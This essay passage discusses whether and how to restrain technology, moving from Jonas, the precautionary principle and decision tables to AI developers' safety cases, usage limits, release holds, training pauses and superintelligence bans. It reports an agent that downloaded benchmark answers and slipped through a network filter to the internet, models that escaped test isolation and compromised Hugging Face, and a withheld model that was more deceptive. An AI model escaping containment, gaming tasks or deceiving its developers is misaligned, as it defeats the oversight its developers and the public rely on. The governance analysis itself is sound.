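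Jonas proposed a new imperative, that the effects of our actions should be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He addressed it to governments more than to individuals, since no private person's choices have effects on that scale. The imperative gives a standard for "should", which the saying does not, but Jonas admitted that he could do little to prove it. Someone who would let humanity end in exchange for pleasure today does not contradict himself. Jonas thought the modern science that gave us these powers had also undermined belief in objective values, and "here is where I get stuck", he said. The lack of proof may not matter much in practice, because nearly everyone wants humanity to survive.

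In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Hans Jonas proposed that in uncertain cases where the stakes are high enough, people should give more weight to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of bliss. He argued that evolution can survive many failures because its changes are small, while modern technology makes large changes, and people may not be able to recover from a failure. People are also freer to refuse the first step in developing a technology than any later one, because the technology gathers momentum. And he thought people can live without the highest good but not with the greatest evil, so a leader might be justified in gambling everything to escape a catastrophe, but not to improve a tolerable world.

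His point about momentum is a partial answer to Shinn. Weizenbaum had observed in 1972 that large computer systems pass a threshold after which nobody fully understands them and too many people depend on them for anyone to switch them off. When development is gradual, a sensible time to stop and think is just before that threshold, even if no one can locate it exactly.

One problem with Jonas's rule of preferring the worse forecast is that people can also make frightening forecasts about not building. Without a new vaccine, for example, a plague might kill a billion people. Another is that if a forecast only has to be terrible, someone with enough imagination can block anything. The rule needs a test of which forecasts are credible and a reason to treat the dangers of acting differently from the dangers of refusing.

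### The precautionary principle

Governments have turned the same concern into law as the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protective action against serious harm before anyone has proved it. The mild version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one excuse for doing nothing but leaves open how much to do. In 1998 a group of scientists and activists at Wingspread in Wisconsin wrote a stronger version, which calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

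Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objected that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including the precautions it requires. If a country closes its nuclear power stations because they might be dangerous, it may burn more coal, which is known to be dangerous. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues later estimated that Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution. Sunstein thought people miss the contradiction because they focus on the risks that frighten them and ignore the ones they are used to.

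This is a strong objection to any rule that says "avoid serious risks" without saying which ones. It is weaker against a rule with a limited scope. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed one in 2006, borrowing conditions from John Rawls. On Gardiner's version, people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, a rule known as maximin, but only if:

- they have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
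- they care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could have outcomes that they cannot accept; and
- the outcomes they are considering are realistic.

The last condition excludes far-fetched scenarios, a limit Jonas's rule needed. The second condition excludes many of Sunstein's examples, because people care a great deal about having electricity.

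Mirror bacteria fit all four conditions, since the danger is realistic, unacceptable and impossible to quantify, and chemists can get most of the benefits in other ways. Speech recognition does not fit them, because disabled people gain a lot from it and surveillance, though bad, is not a catastrophe of that kind. Embryo editing is less clear, because the possible harm to a child is grave but some couples care very much about the benefit.

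Gardiner's principle therefore settles some cases and leaves others to ordinary weighing. Applying it still requires judgement about what counts as unacceptable or realistic. But it can help two people who disagree about mirror bacteria find out which of the four conditions they disagree about, which the saying can't do.

### How the rules come apart

Suppose a project brings a benefit of 100 and carries a 1 per cent risk of a hidden flaw that would cause a loss of 5,000. The expected value of building it is 100 − 0.01 × 5,000, or 50, so someone who goes by expected value would build it. Someone who goes by the worst case would not, because building it could bring a net loss of 4,900 and doing nothing would lose nothing.

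Now suppose a test always catches the flaw and never raises a false alarm. The test and the delay it causes reduce the payoff by 20 in every case. In 99 cases out of 100, the project passes and people get their 100. In the other case, they cancel it. The expected value is 0.99 × 100 − 20, or 79, so waiting for the test is the best choice.

An imperfect test can still be worth running. If it catches the flaw with probability *c*, the expected value of testing first is 30 + 49*c*. This is greater than 50 when *c* is more than 20/49, so the test is worth running if it catches at least 41 per cent of flaws.

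| Choice | Expected value | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Build at once | 50 | −4,900 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 |
| Use a test that always catches the flaw | 79 | −20 |
| Use a test that catches it half the time | 54.5 | −4,920 |

A strict worst-case rule rejects even the perfect test, because someone might pay 20 for it and then have to cancel the project. This absurd result shows why Gardiner restricted the rule. His version would not apply here, because a loss of 20 is acceptable and the example gives a probability.

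In real cases the 1 per cent is usually a guess. The choice between building at once and never building depends on that guess, because building has a positive expected value only if the risk is below 2 per cent. But the perfect test is the best of the three choices for any risk between about 0.4 and 80 per cent. People who disagree greatly about how dangerous a technology is can therefore agree to test it first, provided a good and safe test exists.

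Expected value also has a weakness when a single disaster could be final. A company that builds 100 such projects without testing can expect to come out 5,000 ahead overall, although it has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster. Skipping the tests may be a reasonable policy if the company can absorb the losses. Jonas's refusal to gamble looks most reasonable when a single disaster would end the company, or kill everyone, because there would be no later projects to make up for it.

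The saying is compatible with every row of the table. Someone can agree that being able to build something is not enough reason to build it, and then build it because the expected value is positive, refuse because the worst case is terrible, or wait for the test. In this sense the critics are right that the saying cannot decide a case.

### A question can be useful without supplying the answer

Defenders of the saying can reply that it was never meant to be a decision procedure. "Look before you leap" doesn't settle whether to leap, and people don't consider it worthless for that reason. Under the procedural reading, people only have to deliberate, and they can use their own standards to do so.

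Some evidence from medicine suggests that prompts can matter. In 2009 Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5 per cent of patients to 0.8 per cent after surgical teams in eight hospitals around the world began using a checklist. Much of the checklist consists of questions that every surgeon already knows to ask, such as whether this is the right patient and whether the patient has any allergies. The study had no separate control group, so other changes may explain part of the fall in deaths. When Ontario encouraged all its hospitals to adopt such checklists, David Urbach and colleagues found no significant drop in deaths. One likely explanation is that many teams ticked the boxes without really asking the questions.

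A surgical checklist is also much more specific than the saying. The saying gives people a reason to question a new technology, but a more useful prompt would list the questions: what is the worst realistic outcome, could a test reveal it, who would bear the loss, and when will it be too late to stop?

The saying also has a drawback as a prompt for reflection, because listeners tend to hear it as a no. In January 2008, Weizenbaum sat on a panel at Davos with the founders of LinkedIn and Second Life. According to The New Republic, he raised the question "Do we need this?", and the moderator said he understood that Weizenbaum did not need it. "That's all you understood?" Weizenbaum replied. The mistake was understandable, since people seldom ask this question about technology they like.

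## What the saying asks of AI developers

A list of questions is useful only to a developer who is willing to act on the answers. An AI developer who takes the saying seriously can assess a system before building it, refuse to let it be used for certain purposes, hold back its release, or slow the research itself. Each of these is usually more expensive than the one before.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, thinks developers have to ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, test and guard their models, and he rejects the idea that building AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. All four duties fit Amodei's view, but it assumes that careful building can make the danger small enough. He says Anthropic would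 stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### Assessing before building

The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, was revised in 2018 and requires members to evaluate the risks of the systems they work on, with "extraordinary care" for machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must keep reassessing them while people use it, "or it should not be deployed". This goes further than the procedural reading of the saying, because developers who will not keep reassessing the risks must not deploy the system.

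Reading the code of ethics does not seem to change what programmers decide. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave ethical dilemmas from software work to 63 students and 105 professional developers. Some were told to consider the code of ethics and others were not, and the two groups gave similar answers. The survey did not measure real decisions, but the result resembles what happened with surgical checklists in Ontario, and a prompt may have little effect when the answer has no consequences.

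A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already write them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents to continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Frontier models are the most capable in existence, and reinforcement learning trains them by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability brings complications that are hard to foresee. By November it had made safety cases part of its process, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate protections for research, use by staff and public release.

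Under the September guidelines, several senior managers should also review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report. The managers responsible for a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a serious safety alert in time, the affected run should stop automatically.

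One big advantage of a safety case over a code of ethics is that its assumptions can be shown to be false. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes an example from 20 September. OpenAI was training an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to find information about a person using a stored copy of the web. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent tried to query other search engines directly, and failed. It guessed that the task came from a known benchmark, downloaded the benchmark's questions and looked through them for an answer. It also found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not get there. Because that assumption was false, the argument for continuing the run no longer held, and OpenAI stopped it.

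The safety case, written by employees of the company that wanted to train the model, did not prevent the incident. However, the law now requires some assessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company assesses catastrophic risks under California's frontier model law and the European Union's AI Act.

### Refusing a use

Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a fast program for finding objects in images, as a graduate student. In February 2020 he announced that he had stopped doing computer vision research because the military applications and the threat to privacy had become "impossible to ignore". No test or law required him to stop. He acted much as Weizenbaum hoped scientists would, by saying no when an inner voice told him to.

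Two months later Alexey Bochkovskiy and two colleagues released a better version of YOLO, and other groups have kept improving it. Redmon had published his code for anyone to use, so by the time he objected he had no say over what people did with it. A company that rents out its software keeps more control, because it can put limits in the contract and cut off customers who break them.

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit's access to some of its storage and AI services. *The Guardian* and two partner publications had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft's internal review found evidence that supported parts of the reporting. Microsoft's terms forbid using its products for mass surveillance of civilians. *The Guardian* also reported that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon.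 If it did, Microsoft enforced its terms without stopping the surveillance.

Anthropic lost more by refusing to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million, and the department wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose. When Amodei refused to give way in February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department almost at once and said it contained similar limits.

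Amodei gave a different kind of reason for each limit. He said today's models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a human, and he offered to help make them more reliable. This is conditional restraint. He objected to mass domestic surveillance because it was incompatible with democratic values, and a more accurate model would make the problem worse.

In both cases the outcome depended on written terms, which a company can rewrite. In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, flagged the industry's move into military work as an emerging risk.

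A law is harder to drop. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned a list of practices, originally eight. They include:

- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality;
- building face-recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet;
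- inferring people's emotions at work or in school; and
- using live face recognition in public places for law enforcement.

Even these descriptions leave out details needed to apply the bans. The ban on reading emotions has an exception for medical and safety purposes, and tiredness does not count as an emotion, so an employer may use a camera to check whether a lorry driver is falling asleep. The same ban prevents a call centre from monitoring its workers' voices for anger but does not cover its customers' voices. Police may use live face recognition to look for a kidnapped child, to prevent an imminent terrorist attack or to find a suspect in certain serious crimes, normally with prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The European Commission's guidelines explaining the list run to well over a hundred pages, and companies that break the bans risk fines of up to 7 per cent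 of their worldwide turnover.

A "should not" needs roughly this much detail before an engineer can obey it or a court can enforce it. Almost all of it concerns who uses a system, on whom and for what purpose. The Act mostly does not restrict the underlying capability, so the same face-recognition model can be legal in a phone and illegal in a police camera. The Act also exempts military systems, so the bans would not have addressed Redmon's main worry. The bans do not make developers careful in other ways either. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, for example, ranked Mistral, the leading European AI company, last on safety.

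### Holding back a release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several fluent paragraphs, and withheld the full version because people might use it for fake news, spam or impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students at Brown University had built their own version with about $50,000 worth of computing.

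OpenAI had set no threshold for GPT-2 in advance. It was judging a new kind of risk, and many researchers thought the company was exaggerating for publicity. Delaying the release had few drawbacks and gave outsiders some time to study the model, but nobody knows whether it prevented any harm.

OpenAI later wrote down thresholds. Its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from selling a model that reaches a "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. At the "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards in place during development. A group of its leaders recommends what counts as sufficient, top management can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

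GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, explains that with the right tools the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards, so the threshold determined what OpenAI had to do before the release rather than whether to release the model.

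Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had cancelled the model's October release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Specific tests did stop a release in this case, but only of one model and only until OpenAI had a better one, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November.

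Sometimes the decision to limit a release comes from outside the company. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June, because of security concerns, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with officials approving access customer by customer. Anthropic, by contrast, decided on its own to pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

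A model can do damage without ever going on sale, which is a serious objection to relying on any of this. During OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026, models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models compromised parts of its own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it, but the model could still be stolen or break out on its own.

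One reply is to delay use inside the company too. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers file a digital fingerprint of each new model version with an auditor. For a fixed period, perhaps 10 days at first and up to 90 later, staff could use that version only for safety testing. The auditor could allow other uses sooner in an emergency.

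This would give testers time to find problems before a company relies on a model for its own work. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the models broke out during testing. Better isolation might have, and so might waiting to build models that capable until the isolation was good enough.

### Slowing the research

OpenAI has stopped some of its research twice. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and began rewriting its safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slower pace to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold.

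OpenAI paused training in September after the agent escaped onto the live internet. It first stopped the affected run, then all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any work in which those models used tools. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, although the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* dates the restart to 1 October, 11 days after the incident.

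The failed assumption in the safety case is enough to explain this pause, but there was also public pressure. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story published by KQED, reports that the wider halt came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the company to decide whether its own condition had been met.

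Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no incident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. He wrote that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had, and needed the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that a thief would have to copy. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Amodei was ready to postpone it further. Of these cases, this is the closest to the spirit of the saying, because the company could have started but decided that it should not yet. But "a higher standard" is much vaguer than a failed test, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Anthropic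 has met it by January.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks six weeks will make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates a median delay of 2 to 3 days, about 6 per cent of the six weeks.

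The group got this figure from its model of AI takeoff, the period when AI systems increasingly speed up the research that produces their successors. The simulation delays only the pretraining run. The company's other research continues, so researchers can keep improving their methods and presumably make up most of the lost time later. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Such forecasts depend on many uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, so the finding that the delay is short is more trustworthy than the exact number of days.

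Another of Anthropic's measures, a waiting period, may matter more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. The other estimates in this table are Lifland's.

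| Wait before a new model may help with research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

These figures assume that developers apply the wait to every new model throughout the takeoff. Because the wait repeats with each model, it delays superintelligence by more than the length of a single wait. The total delay is still modest because researchers keep working during each wait with their best existing model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In September Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not achieve that.

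A delay can do more than postpone dangerous AI, and the figure of 2 to 3 days covers only the postponement. If Anthropic spends six weeks making its weights harder to steal, the model will be better protected when it exists, regardless of when superintelligence arrives. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If those researchers stay there, that could easily matter more than the delay.

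A pause might also persuade rivals to pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which one leading company stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows, which limits what the company can lose. Irving admits that a promise to pause only if others do is harder to get than it sounds, because companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing.

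Amodei thinks that stopping altogether would be "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That risk is a reason to limit how long an American company pauses, but it is a weaker argument against a short pause than it looks. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

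### Judging one's own case

Almost every decision in these cases belonged to a company that stood to lose money by saying no. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can cause "a race to the bottom". Executives may find the evidence for a product's safety a little more convincing when their own company is selling it than when a rival is, which is a greater danger than their knowingly selling something lethal.

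Competition has influenced AI developers' written commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards, partly because it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors continued. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both positions are understandable, and Irving's conditional pause has a similar escape clause. But if every company makes its standards depend on its rivals', the least careful company can lower everyone's standards.

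Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful methods are practical and others copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that the leading company has the most influence, but that staying in the lead makes everyone move faster. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that this is a bad bargain if even the most careful company is not careful enough. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

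The November delay counts in Anthropic's favour because it came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, an awkward time to announce that the next product will be late. One such decision is good evidence that commercial pressure does not always determine what the company does, but it can't show what the company would do if the delay had to last two years.

A better reply is to let other people check. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, and Amodei wants the law to require this of every frontier company. He would also let the government block a training run or a release that puts the public at unacceptable risk. Lifland expects officials to make contested judgement calls, because the science of measuring these risks is still poor, but he prefers that to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their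 own work. This seems right, because an official's salary doesn't depend on releasing the model, even though she may know less about it than its developers do.

### What one engineer's refusal can do

An engineer might reasonably ask why she should give up a good job when somebody else will take it. Object detection kept improving after Redmon left. But a frontier company may struggle to replace its best researchers.

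Engineers also have more influence when they refuse together. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse, and the protest changed what the company did for several years, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, but it addresses the replacement problem directly, because under rules that covered every company, nobody would be free to take over the refused work. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by September Sam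 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was discussing a joint voluntary pause with rival laboratories. This followed resignations and public warnings from former researchers, but it also followed the security incidents, so it is hard to tell how much the employees contributed.

Even someone choosing between job offers may have some effect. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few people do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in saying this, but it is plausible, because companies compete hard for these people and want to know why they lose them. If a candidate doesn't give a reason, the company may assume the salary was too low.

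## Should superintelligence be built, and who may decide?

In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton told Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI "to terrorize people". When Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research, Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, "But the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet" (*The Philosopher of Doomsday*, The New Yorker, 2015). Hinton also thought that human-level AI would arrive no sooner than 2070.

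By 2023 Hinton expected it much sooner, and he left Google that May to speak freely about the danger. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with the normal excuse, that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. The excuse is weaker than usual in his case, because for years few people could have replaced him. The New Yorker's *Geoffrey Hinton* reports that most researchers had given up on neural networks.

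Hinton called himself "a kind of latecomer" to worrying about AI's risks. In 2023, MIT Sloan quoted him as wishing he had "a nice, simple solution I could push". Two years later he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. He already thought in 2015 that people would misuse AI, so his forecast had changed more than his moral views.

### Nobody, or nobody yet

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, thinks that nobody should build superintelligence under present conditions. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that the expected result of building it with anything like today's methods is human extinction. It first argues that AI will not stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and the program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from scratch and outplayed every human in three days.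 MIRI then argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and that people could not survive a conflict with something so much more capable.

Critics mostly attack the claim about wrong goals. Today's models usually do roughly what their developers want, which is some evidence against that claim. MIRI can answer that a model too weak to escape human control has reason to behave well whatever its goals are, so good behaviour now may not last.

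If MIRI is right, the usual argument for racing a rival fails. Teller wanted the hydrogen bomb because the Soviets would gain by having it first. But if a country built a superintelligence it could not control, its people would die along with everyone else, so a rival's programme would be a reason to stop that programme rather than start another. People who put the chance of extinction nearer 10 per cent, as many researchers do, cannot dismiss the argument so easily, because they think humanity would probably survive and the winner might gain enormous power.

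Hinton and tens of thousands of others signed a less specific demand, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Its one sentence, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". This is conditional restraint. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be safe in thirty years can sign it, and so can someone who expects the conditions never to be met.

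The first condition resembles the "broad societal consensus" that the 2015 summit wanted before any clinical use of heritable genome editing. In both cases, nobody has the job of announcing when the condition has been met. Many of the scientists who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. Experiments on weaker models can test whether a safety method works on those models, but they leave open whether it still works on something cleverer than the people testing it. Ramsey raised a similar problem about the first IVF baby, though the stakes here are much higher.

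### What delay costs

Bostrom has worried about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone, but he has never wanted people to renounce it. At the meeting where he spoke to Hinton, he said it would be "tragic" if people never developed machine intelligence fully. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) lists an end to ageing and disease among the things a superintelligence would probably achieve. Bostrom thought people would probably have to risk building one sooner or later, and that a superintelligence with friendly motives could then protect them from other dangers, such as wars fought with advanced nanotechnology.

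In a 2026 paper on the optimal timing of superintelligence, he compared building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, old age. He deliberately counted only the interests of people alive now. If a superintelligence ended ageing and disease, so that everyone died at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If they would otherwise live 40 more years on average, a gamble that either kills everyone at once or gives them 1,400 years raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of death is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

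That figure comes from comparing building superintelligence now with never building it, and very few people who want to wait want to wait forever. The same way of counting supports a one-year wait much more readily. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent now, the expected lives saved by waiting a year match or exceed those lost if safety research cuts the chance to about 9.3 per cent or less. For many of the cases he modelled, Bostrom recommended developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. He also warned that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

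Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept a longer delay, because those generations would lose everything to extinction but little to a late start. The main argument against waiting is then that something else might destroy humanity first. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to other risks, such as engineered germs, and tends to increase it otherwise. If those other risks add up to a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, a year's delay has to reduce the chance of extinction from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile.

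Averages also obscure disagreement among the people who would take the risk. A man of 85 with heart failure might reasonably accept a 30 per cent chance of death for a good chance of a cure. His nine-year-old granddaughter has about 75 years to lose and could wait. A surgeon asks each patient separately, but a decision to build superintelligence would apply to both of them.

### Whether the question is a distraction

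Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, thinks AI companies cannot build superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he says that nobody knows how to build it or even whether it is possible, and that making language models bigger will not be nearly enough. He regards the idea that models will design their own superhuman successors as a trope from the 1960s.

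He still wants somebody to intervene. He blames the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's belief that it was in a race for the most powerful technology ever. He compares the tests to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one will go long enough without crashing to win a navigation contest. He thinks the realistic danger is more incidents like the break-in, which companies could avoid by concentrating on useful products.

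Newport's point about ignorance should not reassure us much, because ignorance can end quickly. Nobody knew how to make a hydrogen bomb in January 1951, and the United States tested one in November 1952. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that companies could reach a superhuman AI researcher just by doing more post-training on today's pretrained models. If they are wrong and nobody can build superintelligence, a ban would sacrifice very little. Newport's scepticism is therefore a poor argument against a ban, unless the ban also stops useful work.

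James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes a political objection in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025). He argues that companies gain power by warning of a catastrophe that only they claim to be able to prevent. He says debates about extinction draw attention away from warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance and from air pollution from Elon Musk's AI company near a mostly Black neighbourhood in Memphis. He adds that since the mid-twentieth century, forecasters have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades, which he says is close enough to attract investment but distant enough to put off accountability.

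O'Sullivan's argument applies better to some executives than to MIRI, whose demand would close the companies' most valuable projects. A warning can also be both profitable and true. The essay is stronger when it argues that once people accept superintelligence as inevitable, "we stop asking whether it should be built", and a small group of technologists decides for everyone. Supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence could agree with this, since they want public consent before anyone builds it.

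### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a middle course between prohibition and unrestricted development. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call it "imperative" to continue building smarter AI but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

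They prefer to use perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as a measure that companies could share. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Suppose a model predicts each word of a four-word sentence in turn, and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product of these is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

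Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, has a drawback as a limit on AI "relative to people". In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to predict the next piece of a text and found that even quite small language models did better. By this measure AI surpassed people years ago, when it could not reliably do a clerk's job, so the human score doesn't help in deciding where to set the limit.

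Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own losses, but argued that a limit based on loss has three drawbacks, including that loss describes a model after pretraining and ignores the reinforcement learning that follows. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models.

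| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 is more capable. Pachocki himself had acknowledged that perplexity doesn't measure progress outside pretraining.

The other two drawbacks concern how companies would respond to such a rule. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that they could very easily worsen a model's perplexity score without making the model weaker. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives some real words a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. Companies might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which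 Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models with unintended aims. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises of this kind contributed to some recent incidents.

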